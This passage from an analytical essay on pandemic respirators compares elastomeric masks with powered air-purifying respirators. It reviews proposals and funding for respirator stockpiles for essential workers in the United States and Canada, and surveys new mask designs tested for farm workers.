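Both devices make conversation harder. An elastomeric muffles the voice, though some models have a speaking diaphragm or a clear front. A PAPR leaves the mouth free, but its fan makes it harder to hear, and looser hoods need a stronger, noisier fan. The systematic review found that PAPR wearers tolerated heat better and saw better, but rated the device lower for hearing, communication, mobility and dexterity. Esvelt, Mueller and Sunil were therefore only partly right to call PAPRs far more comfortable. Trials have also been too short to establish how comfortable PAPRs are over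 long shifts. In *Bubble-PAPR*, a British hospital trial of the kind of hood pictured in their essay, 91 staff wore the hood for a median of 45 minutes.

Batteries matter most in the disasters that PAPRs are supposed to prevent. A government would store the batteries for years, then issue them to the workers who keep the electricity on. If those workers couldn't prevent a power cut, their respirators would soon stop working too. Esvelt, Mueller and Sunil mention battery life only as a factor in price. Elastomerics need no power, so they are the safer choice for a long emergency.

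The Federation of American Scientists cites early NIOSH results showing that users can disinfect elastomerics safely. PAPRs also need cleaning, since their hoods and hoses pick up contamination. The review found a trend towards less contamination of wearers with PAPRs, but only in low-quality simulations. A hood removes the need for a fit test, but people at the Johns Hopkins meeting still wanted quick training in how to put PAPRs on and take them off safely.

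### Elastomerics that filter exhaled air

Before COVID-19, every elastomeric respirator on the market had an exhalation valve that released the wearer's breath unfiltered. Because of the valve, hospitals feared for their patients, and the masks were kept out of sterile areas. During the pandemic, manufacturers removed the valve or put a filter over it, and NIOSH approved the new models. The Federation of American Scientists names two, the Dentec Comfort-Air Nx and the ElastoMaskPro.

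A mask that filters both inhaled and exhaled air protects people more when everyone wears one. If an infected worker's mask stops 90% of the virus and a colleague's mask stops 90% of the rest, only 1% gets through. An ordinary PAPR lacks this added benefit because it doesn't filter the air its wearer exhales.

The Strategic National Stockpile bought 375,000 of the new elastomerics in 2021 and sent 96,000 to hospitals, fire departments and others who had asked for them. *Examining the Roles of Training, Fit Testing, and Safety Climate* (Edirisooriya and Haas, 2023) surveyed 882 users at 32 of these organisations. Just over half the users were health workers, and the rest were first responders. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated their confidence in their own protection at 68.6 for the new models and 64.5 for models with an ordinary valve. The two kinds protect the wearer equally, so users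 probably misunderstood what the valve does.

Training made a larger difference. Trained users rated their confidence in the mask's protection against COVID-19 at 80.2, and untrained users rated theirs at 63.8. The survey measured confidence, not infections, and respondents volunteered, so it cannot show that training made anyone safer. About a third of respondents had not yet had a fit test, although some of them answered while their employers were still handing out the masks. In an emergency, even organisations with existing respirator programmes can evidently distribute masks before fit testing everyone who receives one.

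The new models fixed the problem of exhaled air but little else. They still need a good seal and ideally a fit test, and they may feel damper without the valve that let warm breath out easily. *Elastomeric Respirators for COVID-19* objects more broadly that existing elastomerics were not designed mainly for health care or pandemics and need more development.

None of this is a good reason to delay a first purchase, because an imperfect elastomeric is much better than having no N95s left. The nine-to-one split looks sensible on cost, but it would be better to assign PAPRs by how dangerous the job is as well as by who can wear a mask. Mulhall and colleagues suggest giving the most protective equipment to high-risk roles, such as those in health care and food processing. Control-room operators also seem like good candidates, since they work close together and are hard to replace.

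### Proposals for buying them

In April 2024 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security brought together those who would have to act: the director of the Strategic National Stockpile, NIOSH, hospital and nursing associations, and manufacturers including 3M. Walker and colleagues report wide agreement on the merits of reusable respirators and some impatience. Several participants said the discussion had gone on for over two decades.

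Money was the main obstacle. The stockpile was traditionally meant to hold products with no commercial alternative, such as certain vaccines. It had no specific mandate for protective equipment and had bought it with supplemental funds that had since run out. Manufacturers wanted orders over several years that specified sizes, filters and approvals. They could not justify a factory that would run at full capacity in one emergency and then close. Aman Patel, who was at the meeting, has similarly objected that weak demand, not technology, was holding the field back.

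The Center recommended a first purchase of 200,000 reusable respirators for about $10 million, or $50 each, to cover many of the hospital workers most at risk in the first months. It wanted later purchases spread over the products' shelf life, with reusables replacing N95s as those expired. The first purchase was only 0.3% of the 58 million units in the study, and fewer than the stockpile had bought in 2021. Mulhall and colleagues assume about 279,000 of those remained. But the meeting had considered only health care, and the Center asked for modelling to decide how many more to buy. It proposed planning for a virus that spreads like the Omicron variant of COVID-19 and kills like the 1918 influenza.

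In a memo to the administration that would take office in 2025, the Federation of American Scientists calculated that the national stockpile, which held about 540 million N95s in 2022, would last 10.8 days if the country's roughly 50 million essential workers each used one a day. Covering 150 days at that rate would take 7.5 billion N95s. Buying one elastomeric respirator for each worker instead would cost $1 billion to $2 billion, plus the cost of replacement filters.

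Its main proposal was to require employers to keep these respirators. Operators of critical infrastructure that receive federal money for disaster preparedness would have to hold at least one reusable respirator per critical worker, and an OSHA rule would cover other workplaces. The Federation put the cost at about $3 per worker per year. Employers could instead pay a manufacturer for the option to buy respirators quickly, but workers might then face the virus before the equipment arrived. The rule would create steady private demand, whereas the Johns Hopkins proposal left demand mostly to Congress.

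The $3 covers little more than the respirator. An employer who hands out elastomerics must normally run a full respirator programme, with medical evaluations as well as fit tests. The Federation wanted OSHA to announce in advance when it would relax those rules in a pandemic. Relaxing them would get workers into masks sooner, but it would also bring back the poor seals that made N95s inadequate. It would be better to fit-test workers when their employers buy the masks, even if nobody repeats the test every year.

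The Federation also wanted the national stockpile to spend most of its new money for protective equipment on reusables and to promise to buy better models once they existed. It therefore supported both buying current respirators and improving them.

Philanthropic funders followed the same reasoning. Open Philanthropy had earlier recommended $400,000 to the non-profit Convergent Research for several biosecurity projects, including next-generation protective equipment. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, preferred to create demand for technology that already worked. It granted $539,800 to the Johns Hopkins center to persuade Congress to put reusable respirators in the national stockpile, roughly tripling the center's resources for that goal. It also gave Blueprint $84,000 for a workshop in Singapore with East and Southeast Asian countries that together have over 700 million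 people and make much of the world's protective equipment. The two grants totalled about a fiftieth of the $30 million that Rethink Priorities had tentatively budgeted for designing a suit.

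## 2025 and 2026: plans and policy for stockpiles

By 2025 Andrew Snyder-Beattie was recommending elastomeric respirators, which anyone could buy for less than $50, rather than the suit he had asked for in 2022, which did not yet exist. He set out the new plan in *The four pillars*, an essay on defending against engineered pathogens with protective equipment, germ-free buildings, early detection, and medicines developed after an attack. He thought the first three could give widespread protection by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion.

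### Thirty million respirators

Snyder-Beattie focused on breathing because air is harder to clean than water, food or surfaces, and people cannot hold their breath for long. He compared the daily cost of five kinds of equipment, assuming each would be used for six months.

| Equipment | Protection factor | Price per unit | Cost per person per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | Below 10 | $0.05–$0.10 | $0.05–$0.10 |
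| N95 | 10–100 | $0.50–$1 | $0.25–$0.50 |
| Elastomeric half mask | 100 to over 1,000 | $20–$80 | $0.10–$0.50 |
| PAPR | 10,000 | $600–$2,500 | $5–$15 |
| Hazmat suit with its own air tank | 1 million | $2,000–$10,000 | $50–$100 |

On these figures, an elastomeric respirator gives about ten times the protection of an N95 for the same daily cost or less. A PAPR costs 30 to 50 times as much per day as an elastomeric. The suit is expensive mainly because its tank lasts only 30 to 60 minutes, so a worker would need 8 to 16 refills per shift at about $5 each.

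The protection factors are optimistic. Snyder-Beattie wrote that properly worn elastomeric respirators consistently exceed 100, whereas OSHA assumes 10. Many people would get 100 or more, but planners could not count on that for everyone.

He estimated that protecting 12 to 45 million American workers would probably keep essential infrastructure from collapsing. He aimed to stockpile 30 million respirators for less than $500 million by the end of 2027, and to get them to most critical workers within 24 hours of an emergency.

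That budget allows less than $17 per respirator. The cheapest elastomeric in his comparison costs $20, so 30 million would cost $600 million. His argument also requires masks that filter exhaled air, and the ElastoMaskPro, one of the few such models, sells for about $40. At that price, 30 million would cost $1.2 billion, and $500 million would buy 12.5 million, barely enough for the smallest workforce he considers. He expected that a dedicated effort would cut the price substantially, and noted that some overseas manufacturers claim to make elastomerics for less than $5. A buyer of millions could well get below $17, but it is unclear whether a mask at that price would also have an exhalation filter, American approval and a good seal on most faces.

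Snyder-Beattie points out that even the higher figure, $2 billion for 40 million respirators at $50 each, is less than the cost of one B-2 bomber. But a government would need to replace the respirators periodically. He says elastomerics can last more than ten years in storage, though his notes give about five years as the usual recommended life. Replacing a $500 million stockpile every five years would cost an average of $100 million a year.

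The budget may also leave out delivery. One reader asked whether it covered getting masks to workers within 24 hours during a global emergency, and doubted that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) could do it. Another suggested the Defense Logistics Agency, which already delivers supplies to disaster sites, but nobody estimated the cost.

The earlier officials notice a pathogen, the more time they have to deliver masks. Snyder-Beattie aims to detect it when 0.1% of people have caught it, and assumes that infections double every three days. At that rate, infections would grow fivefold in a week, to 0.5%, so nearly all workers would still be healthy if their masks arrived by then. If officials noticed only when 10% had caught it, about half the population would have been infected a week later.

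### From 100 to 10,000

Snyder-Beattie argued that a protection factor of 100 might be enough to stop any pathogen from spreading between people, as long as the masks also filter the air the wearer breathes out (source control). If an infected worker's mask lets out 1% of the virus in their breath, and a colleague's mask lets in 1% of what reaches it, the colleague inhales a ten-thousandth of what they would if neither wore a mask.

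He checked this against measles, estimating that someone with the disease infects at most one person about every four minutes in a typical workplace. Making infection 10,000 times less likely would lengthen that to 40,000 minutes, which is about 28 days of continuous contact, or 83 eight-hour shifts. An engineered pathogen might spread more easily than measles, but he thought there must be an upper limit on how easily it could spread because people can breathe out only a limited amount of aerosol.

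If the infected worker's mask has an ordinary exhalation valve, the colleague is protected only by the factor of 100 from their own mask. That extends four minutes to less than seven hours, which is shorter than a shift. Even a mask without a valve may protect others less than it protects the wearer, because breathing in pulls the facepiece against the skin and breathing out pushes it away. A fit test measures only what leaks in.

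Poor fit reduces protection more here than in the usual calculation, because the two wearers' protection factors are multiplied. If each has a factor of 10, the combined factor is 100, which again gives less than seven hours. In the 2006 NIOSH tests, elastomerics averaged 36 on people without a fit test, though with N95-grade filters. Two such wearers would have a combined factor of about 1,300, enough for 11 shifts. The worst-fitting 5% had factors below 7, and two people with a factor of 7 would have about three hours.

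Snyder-Beattie expected people to wear the equipment as well as they could if infection meant certain death. Many would probably shave and tighten their straps out of fear, but fear would not help them notice air leaking in beside the nose.

They would also have to take the masks off to eat. Suppose two colleagues wear perfect masks all day except during a 24-minute lunch in the same room. Lunch is 5% of the shift, so each inhales about 5% of what they would have inhaled without a mask, and the protection factor for the whole day falls from 10,000 to 20. The measles estimate implies that 24 minutes is long enough to infect six people. An employer who buys good respirators but keeps the canteen open would therefore lose most of the benefit. Snyder-Beattie assumed that workers would have safe places to eat and sleep, and thought that isolation and distancing could provide them in most pandemics.

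The argument is weaker for mirror bacteria, hypothetical bacteria built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. They might evade immune defences and persist in soil, water and dust. Workers would then inhale them from the environment as well as from one another. Only a worker's own mask would filter bacteria from the environment, so a worker outdoors would have a protection factor of 100 instead of 10,000. Snyder-Beattie was less confident that this would be enough. He suggested storing elastomerics that reach 300 or 1,000, despite the likely extra cost, or adding an improvised PAPR over the mask. Some military gas masks exceed 10,000.

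Homes would be a bigger problem than respirators. In rough first tests, Coefficient Giving staff used only tape and towels to keep particles out of a room, and cut particles of the hardest-to-filter sizes about 30-fold. Someone who works outdoors for eight hours in a respirator with a protection factor of 100 and spends the other sixteen in such a room would inhale nearly seven times as many of these particles at home as at work. A better respirator would hardly lower their total dose. Snyder-Beattie wanted instructions that would let ordinary people convert a building within two weeks and cut the pathogens inside by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

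### What funders are doing

Snyder-Beattie is the managing director for biosecurity at Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, so the essay also indicated where the foundation's money might go. Coefficient Giving expected to spend more than $100 million on biosecurity in 2026, according to its *Request for Proposals*, which closed that May. The request invited projects to stockpile protective equipment, persuade governments to store elastomeric respirators for vital workers, and recruit other philanthropists to support national stockpiles. Its examples did not include a new suit or respirator.

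ProEquip, an existing Coefficient Giving grantee, is working to stockpile respirators for essential workers in the United States and distribute them in an emergency. Coefficient Giving did not state the size of its grant or how many respirators ProEquip had bought, so progress towards 30 million is unclear. A private stockpile could be built without waiting for Congress, but $500 million is several years of the foundation's biosecurity spending at its 2026 rate. Someone would also have to pay to store and replace the respirators for decades.

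Coefficient Giving staff want the work to spread abroad. They aim for at least three countries, with a combined population of 500 million or more, to have six months of protective equipment for all critical workers by the end of 2027. The United States, Japan and South Korea together would just meet the population threshold. N95s count towards the target, as do elastomerics and PAPRs, so a country could meet it with N95s, which Blueprint and Gryphon judged inadequate for shared indoor work in their 2024 study.

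Few people are available to do this work. BlueDot, a non-profit that trains people to work on AI safety and biosecurity, conducted more than 50 expert interviews before trying to recruit experienced entrepreneurs to build stockpiles. It knew of fewer than ten people working on the problem full-time, including one or two designing better elastomerics. It estimated that stockpiles for North America would cost $1 billion to $20 billion. The low end of that range is twice Snyder-Beattie's budget for the United States.

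BlueDot considered three sources of money: the federal stockpile, philanthropists, and investors in a company that would sell pandemic insurance to critical industries. It thought philanthropists were the most likely to pay, and expected very little American spending on effective stockpiles unless someone intervened. Insurance would create paying customers before an emergency, but a power company has much less reason to insure the water plant and food suppliers its workers depend on than to insure its own control room. BlueDot's *Respirator Stockpile Advocacy* proposed a simpler project, a two- to three-year campaign to persuade one government to keep a six-month stockpile and replace its contents regularly.

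If the stockpiles are too small, people may have to make their own respirators. Coefficient Giving staff want to have a tested design by the end of 2027. Untrained people should be able to build it from things found in more than 80% of American homes, and it should cut particle levels at least a thousandfold for four hours. The staff would measure this by PM10, the mass of particles up to 10 micrometres across. Larger particles dominate that measure and are easier to filter, so a design could pass while letting through a larger share of the finest particles.

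*The four pillars* sketches such a device: a homemade PAPR with a filter of fibreglass insulation, a fan from a vacuum cleaner or car heater, phone batteries, and a hood made from plastic bags and melted water bottles. The materials are abundant. About 70% of American houses contain fibreglass insulation, and almost 90% of homes have a vacuum cleaner. Powering the device would be harder. A commercial PAPR draws about 10 watts, or 80 watt-hours over an eight-hour shift, and a phone battery holds roughly 15 watt-hours, so one shift would drain five or six phones. A mains vacuum cleaner can draw a hundred times as much power as a PAPR, so its motor would be useless away from a socket. The builder would also have to keep loose glass fibres out of the airflow.

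Even PanFab's engineers, with proper filters, needed three months to make their first prototypes. Untrained households would probably do much worse without a way to check their work. Coefficient Giving therefore also invited proposals for a very cheap device to measure particles inside a respirator. The same device could warn people wearing store-bought elastomeric respirators about leaks, and might be more useful for that than for checking homemade masks.

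Buying masks in advance is far easier than making them, and masks already at home don't have to be delivered during an emergency. The Federation of American Scientists proposed in its 2024 memo that FEMA encourage households to keep reusable respirators in their emergency kits.

### The United States government

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Reusable Respirators to Protect Workers at Risk During Emergencies* (2025) asked Congress for annual funding for reusable respirators in the Strategic National Stockpile. It also asked Congress to direct the stockpile and the federal body that coordinates emergency medical supplies to issue a formal requirement for these respirators. The requirement matters because the stockpile had no specific mandate for protective equipment. The Center stressed American manufacturing because the great majority of the stockpile's respirators were foreign-made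 disposables, and countries would compete for the same supply in a crisis.

An executive order of 18 March 2025 called for federal policy to move towards more preparedness at state and local level. In response, ASPR, the agency that runs the national stockpile, launched a programme to help states, cities, tribes and territories build their own stockpiles. The programme offers advice, planning tools and help with exercises.

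In September 2026, ASPR said that local stockpiles should be the first source of commercially available products, while the federal reserve concentrates on specialised medicines and supplies that are hard to buy elsewhere (ASPR 2026). The federal reserve still helps when local supplies run out, and it offers some of its equipment to local stockpiles. However, local stockpiles have no dedicated federal funding.

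Elastomeric respirators are ordinary commercial products, so this policy leaves them mainly to the states. This makes some sense because supplies from a local stockpile can reach a hospital or power station faster than those from a federal warehouse. But a state that protects its power workers also benefits its neighbours, so each state has a reason to spend too little. ASPR praises North Dakota for expanding a small stockpile in a garage into a statewide one, though one well-prepared small state is weak evidence that others will follow. The Federation of American Scientists had already reported that many states were getting rid of protective equipment bought in 2020 as it expired.

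Some states require hospitals to keep supplies. The Federation cites California and New York, where hospitals must hold enough for one to three months. Most of these hospitals still use disposable N95s. The Federation blames this largely on slow reviews of product choices, and estimates that switching to reusables would probably save the hospitals money. The state rules don't cover workers in power, water or food.

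Snyder-Beattie reports that the health and homeland security departments bought about 2.7 million elastomerics in 2023 and 2024, compared with the 375,000 that the national stockpile ordered in 2021. The 2.7 million is 9% of his goal and less than 5% of the 58 million units in the Blueprint and Gryphon study. The purchase shows that federal agencies can buy millions of reusable respirators without a new design. But it came before the shift towards the states, and ASPR's September 2026 description of the reserve's priorities does not mention respirators.

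ASPR also reports a $250 million investment in domestic supplies of protective equipment and raw materials. Factories help later in a pandemic, but they cannot replace stockpiles in the first weeks, and their workers may stay at home. Federal planners expect up to 40% of workers to be absent in an extreme pandemic, so the Federation wanted subsidised manufacturers to store respirators for their own staff.

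Buyers also have to choose which models to stockpile. Moore and colleagues advise employers to stockpile the tight-fitting models on which their workers have passed a fit test. A state or charity that buys millions of one cheap model cannot choose it this way for people who have never worn a respirator. Offering several sizes or testing workers in advance would raise the cost, but either would improve protection more than a slightly better filter would.

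### Canada and other countries

In October 2026, Canada's federal auditor published *Public Health Emergency Stockpile* (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, 2026). *Poor oversight and vague outlines* (Smith, 2026) reports that the audit found the Public Health Agency of Canada had not managed its emergency stockpiles effectively. The National Post described a federal reserve full of expired protective equipment from the pandemic. The government accepted the auditor's recommendations and pointed to recent progress, according to *Auditor General Finds Costly Failures in Canadian Emergency Medical Stockpile* (NetNewsLedger, 2026).

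Elastomeric respirators would reduce this problem but not remove it, since their filters expire too. Governments could avoid some of the waste by sending older stock to hospitals and factories that use the same model every day.

Snyder-Beattie says that all citizens of Finland and Switzerland have access to bomb shelters that are also built to withstand biological and chemical threats. These could serve as the clean rooms people would need if mirror bacteria spread, at least while food lasted, but the two countries have only about 0.2% of the world's population. Mulhall and colleagues expect most countries to have too few adequate respirators for vital workers, as the United States does, because China and the United States make most of the world's supply.

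### New devices

No new device has yet met the 2022 specification. The closest candidates appear in the National Academies' *Personal Protective Equipment for Influenza A(H5N1) in High-Risk Farm Settings* (2026), the record of a workshop on protecting farm workers from bird flu. Farms are a demanding test because the work is hot and dirty and many farms have no programme for fitting respirators.

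The most unusual design is a wearable air curtain from Taza Aya, a start-up founded by researchers at the University of Michigan. A backpack draws in air and passes it through an electrically charged gas, or plasma, that inactivates viruses. Nozzles clipped to a hard hat then blow the treated air down in front of the face. The device has no seal, so it needs no fit test and works with a beard. The wearer can also eat and drink without losing protection.

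In third-party tests, wearers inhaled 99.8% less viral aerosol, a protection factor of 500. An unprotected person standing close to a wearer inhaled 95% less, a factor of 20. If the two effects multiply when both people wear the device, the combined factor would be 10,000, the same as for two well-fitting elastomerics, but this would need to be tested separately. The backpack weighs 9.5 pounds (4.3 kg), and its battery lasts 7.5 hours, just short of a normal shift. At the time of the workshop, the company was still testing a second prototype at a turkey-processing business. The device will probably be more expensive and harder to store than a rubber mask because it needs pumps, a battery and plasma equipment.

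Airgami, a folded, reusable mask, got further. Its filter stopped more than 95% of the hardest-to-catch particles, and users could rinse the mask and disinfect it with heat. Its maker, Air99, sold 55,000 between 2021 and 2023, then stopped production. Richard Gordon, the company's chief executive, told the workshop that to supply dairy and poultry farms, Air99 would have to change the design and cut the cost a hundredfold.

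Gordon blamed a circular problem in which customers would order only N95-certified masks, certification required a factory, and he could not build a factory without orders. During COVID-19, an emergency authorisation temporarily let him sell without the certificate, but Airgami sold out in one month and had few orders in the next. Prizes were too small to help. A federal mask competition drew nearly 1,500 entries and divided $500,000 among 14 winners, about $36,000 each.

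Aman Patel's argument that companies would develop better equipment if buyers wanted it therefore needs qualifying. A large advance order might have paid for Gordon's factory, but only if the buyer had committed before certification. The order alone would not have made the mask a hundred times cheaper.

Researchers at the workshop also discussed fabrics that change their pore size in response to danger and facepieces that reshape themselves to fit the wearer, both still research aims. James Coburn, who works on protective equipment at ARPA-H, the federal agency for high-risk health research, warned that devices without a face seal may need new testing standards before buyers trust them. He also said that the market's underlying problems had persisted through COVID-19 and that demand had fallen sharply after the pandemic.
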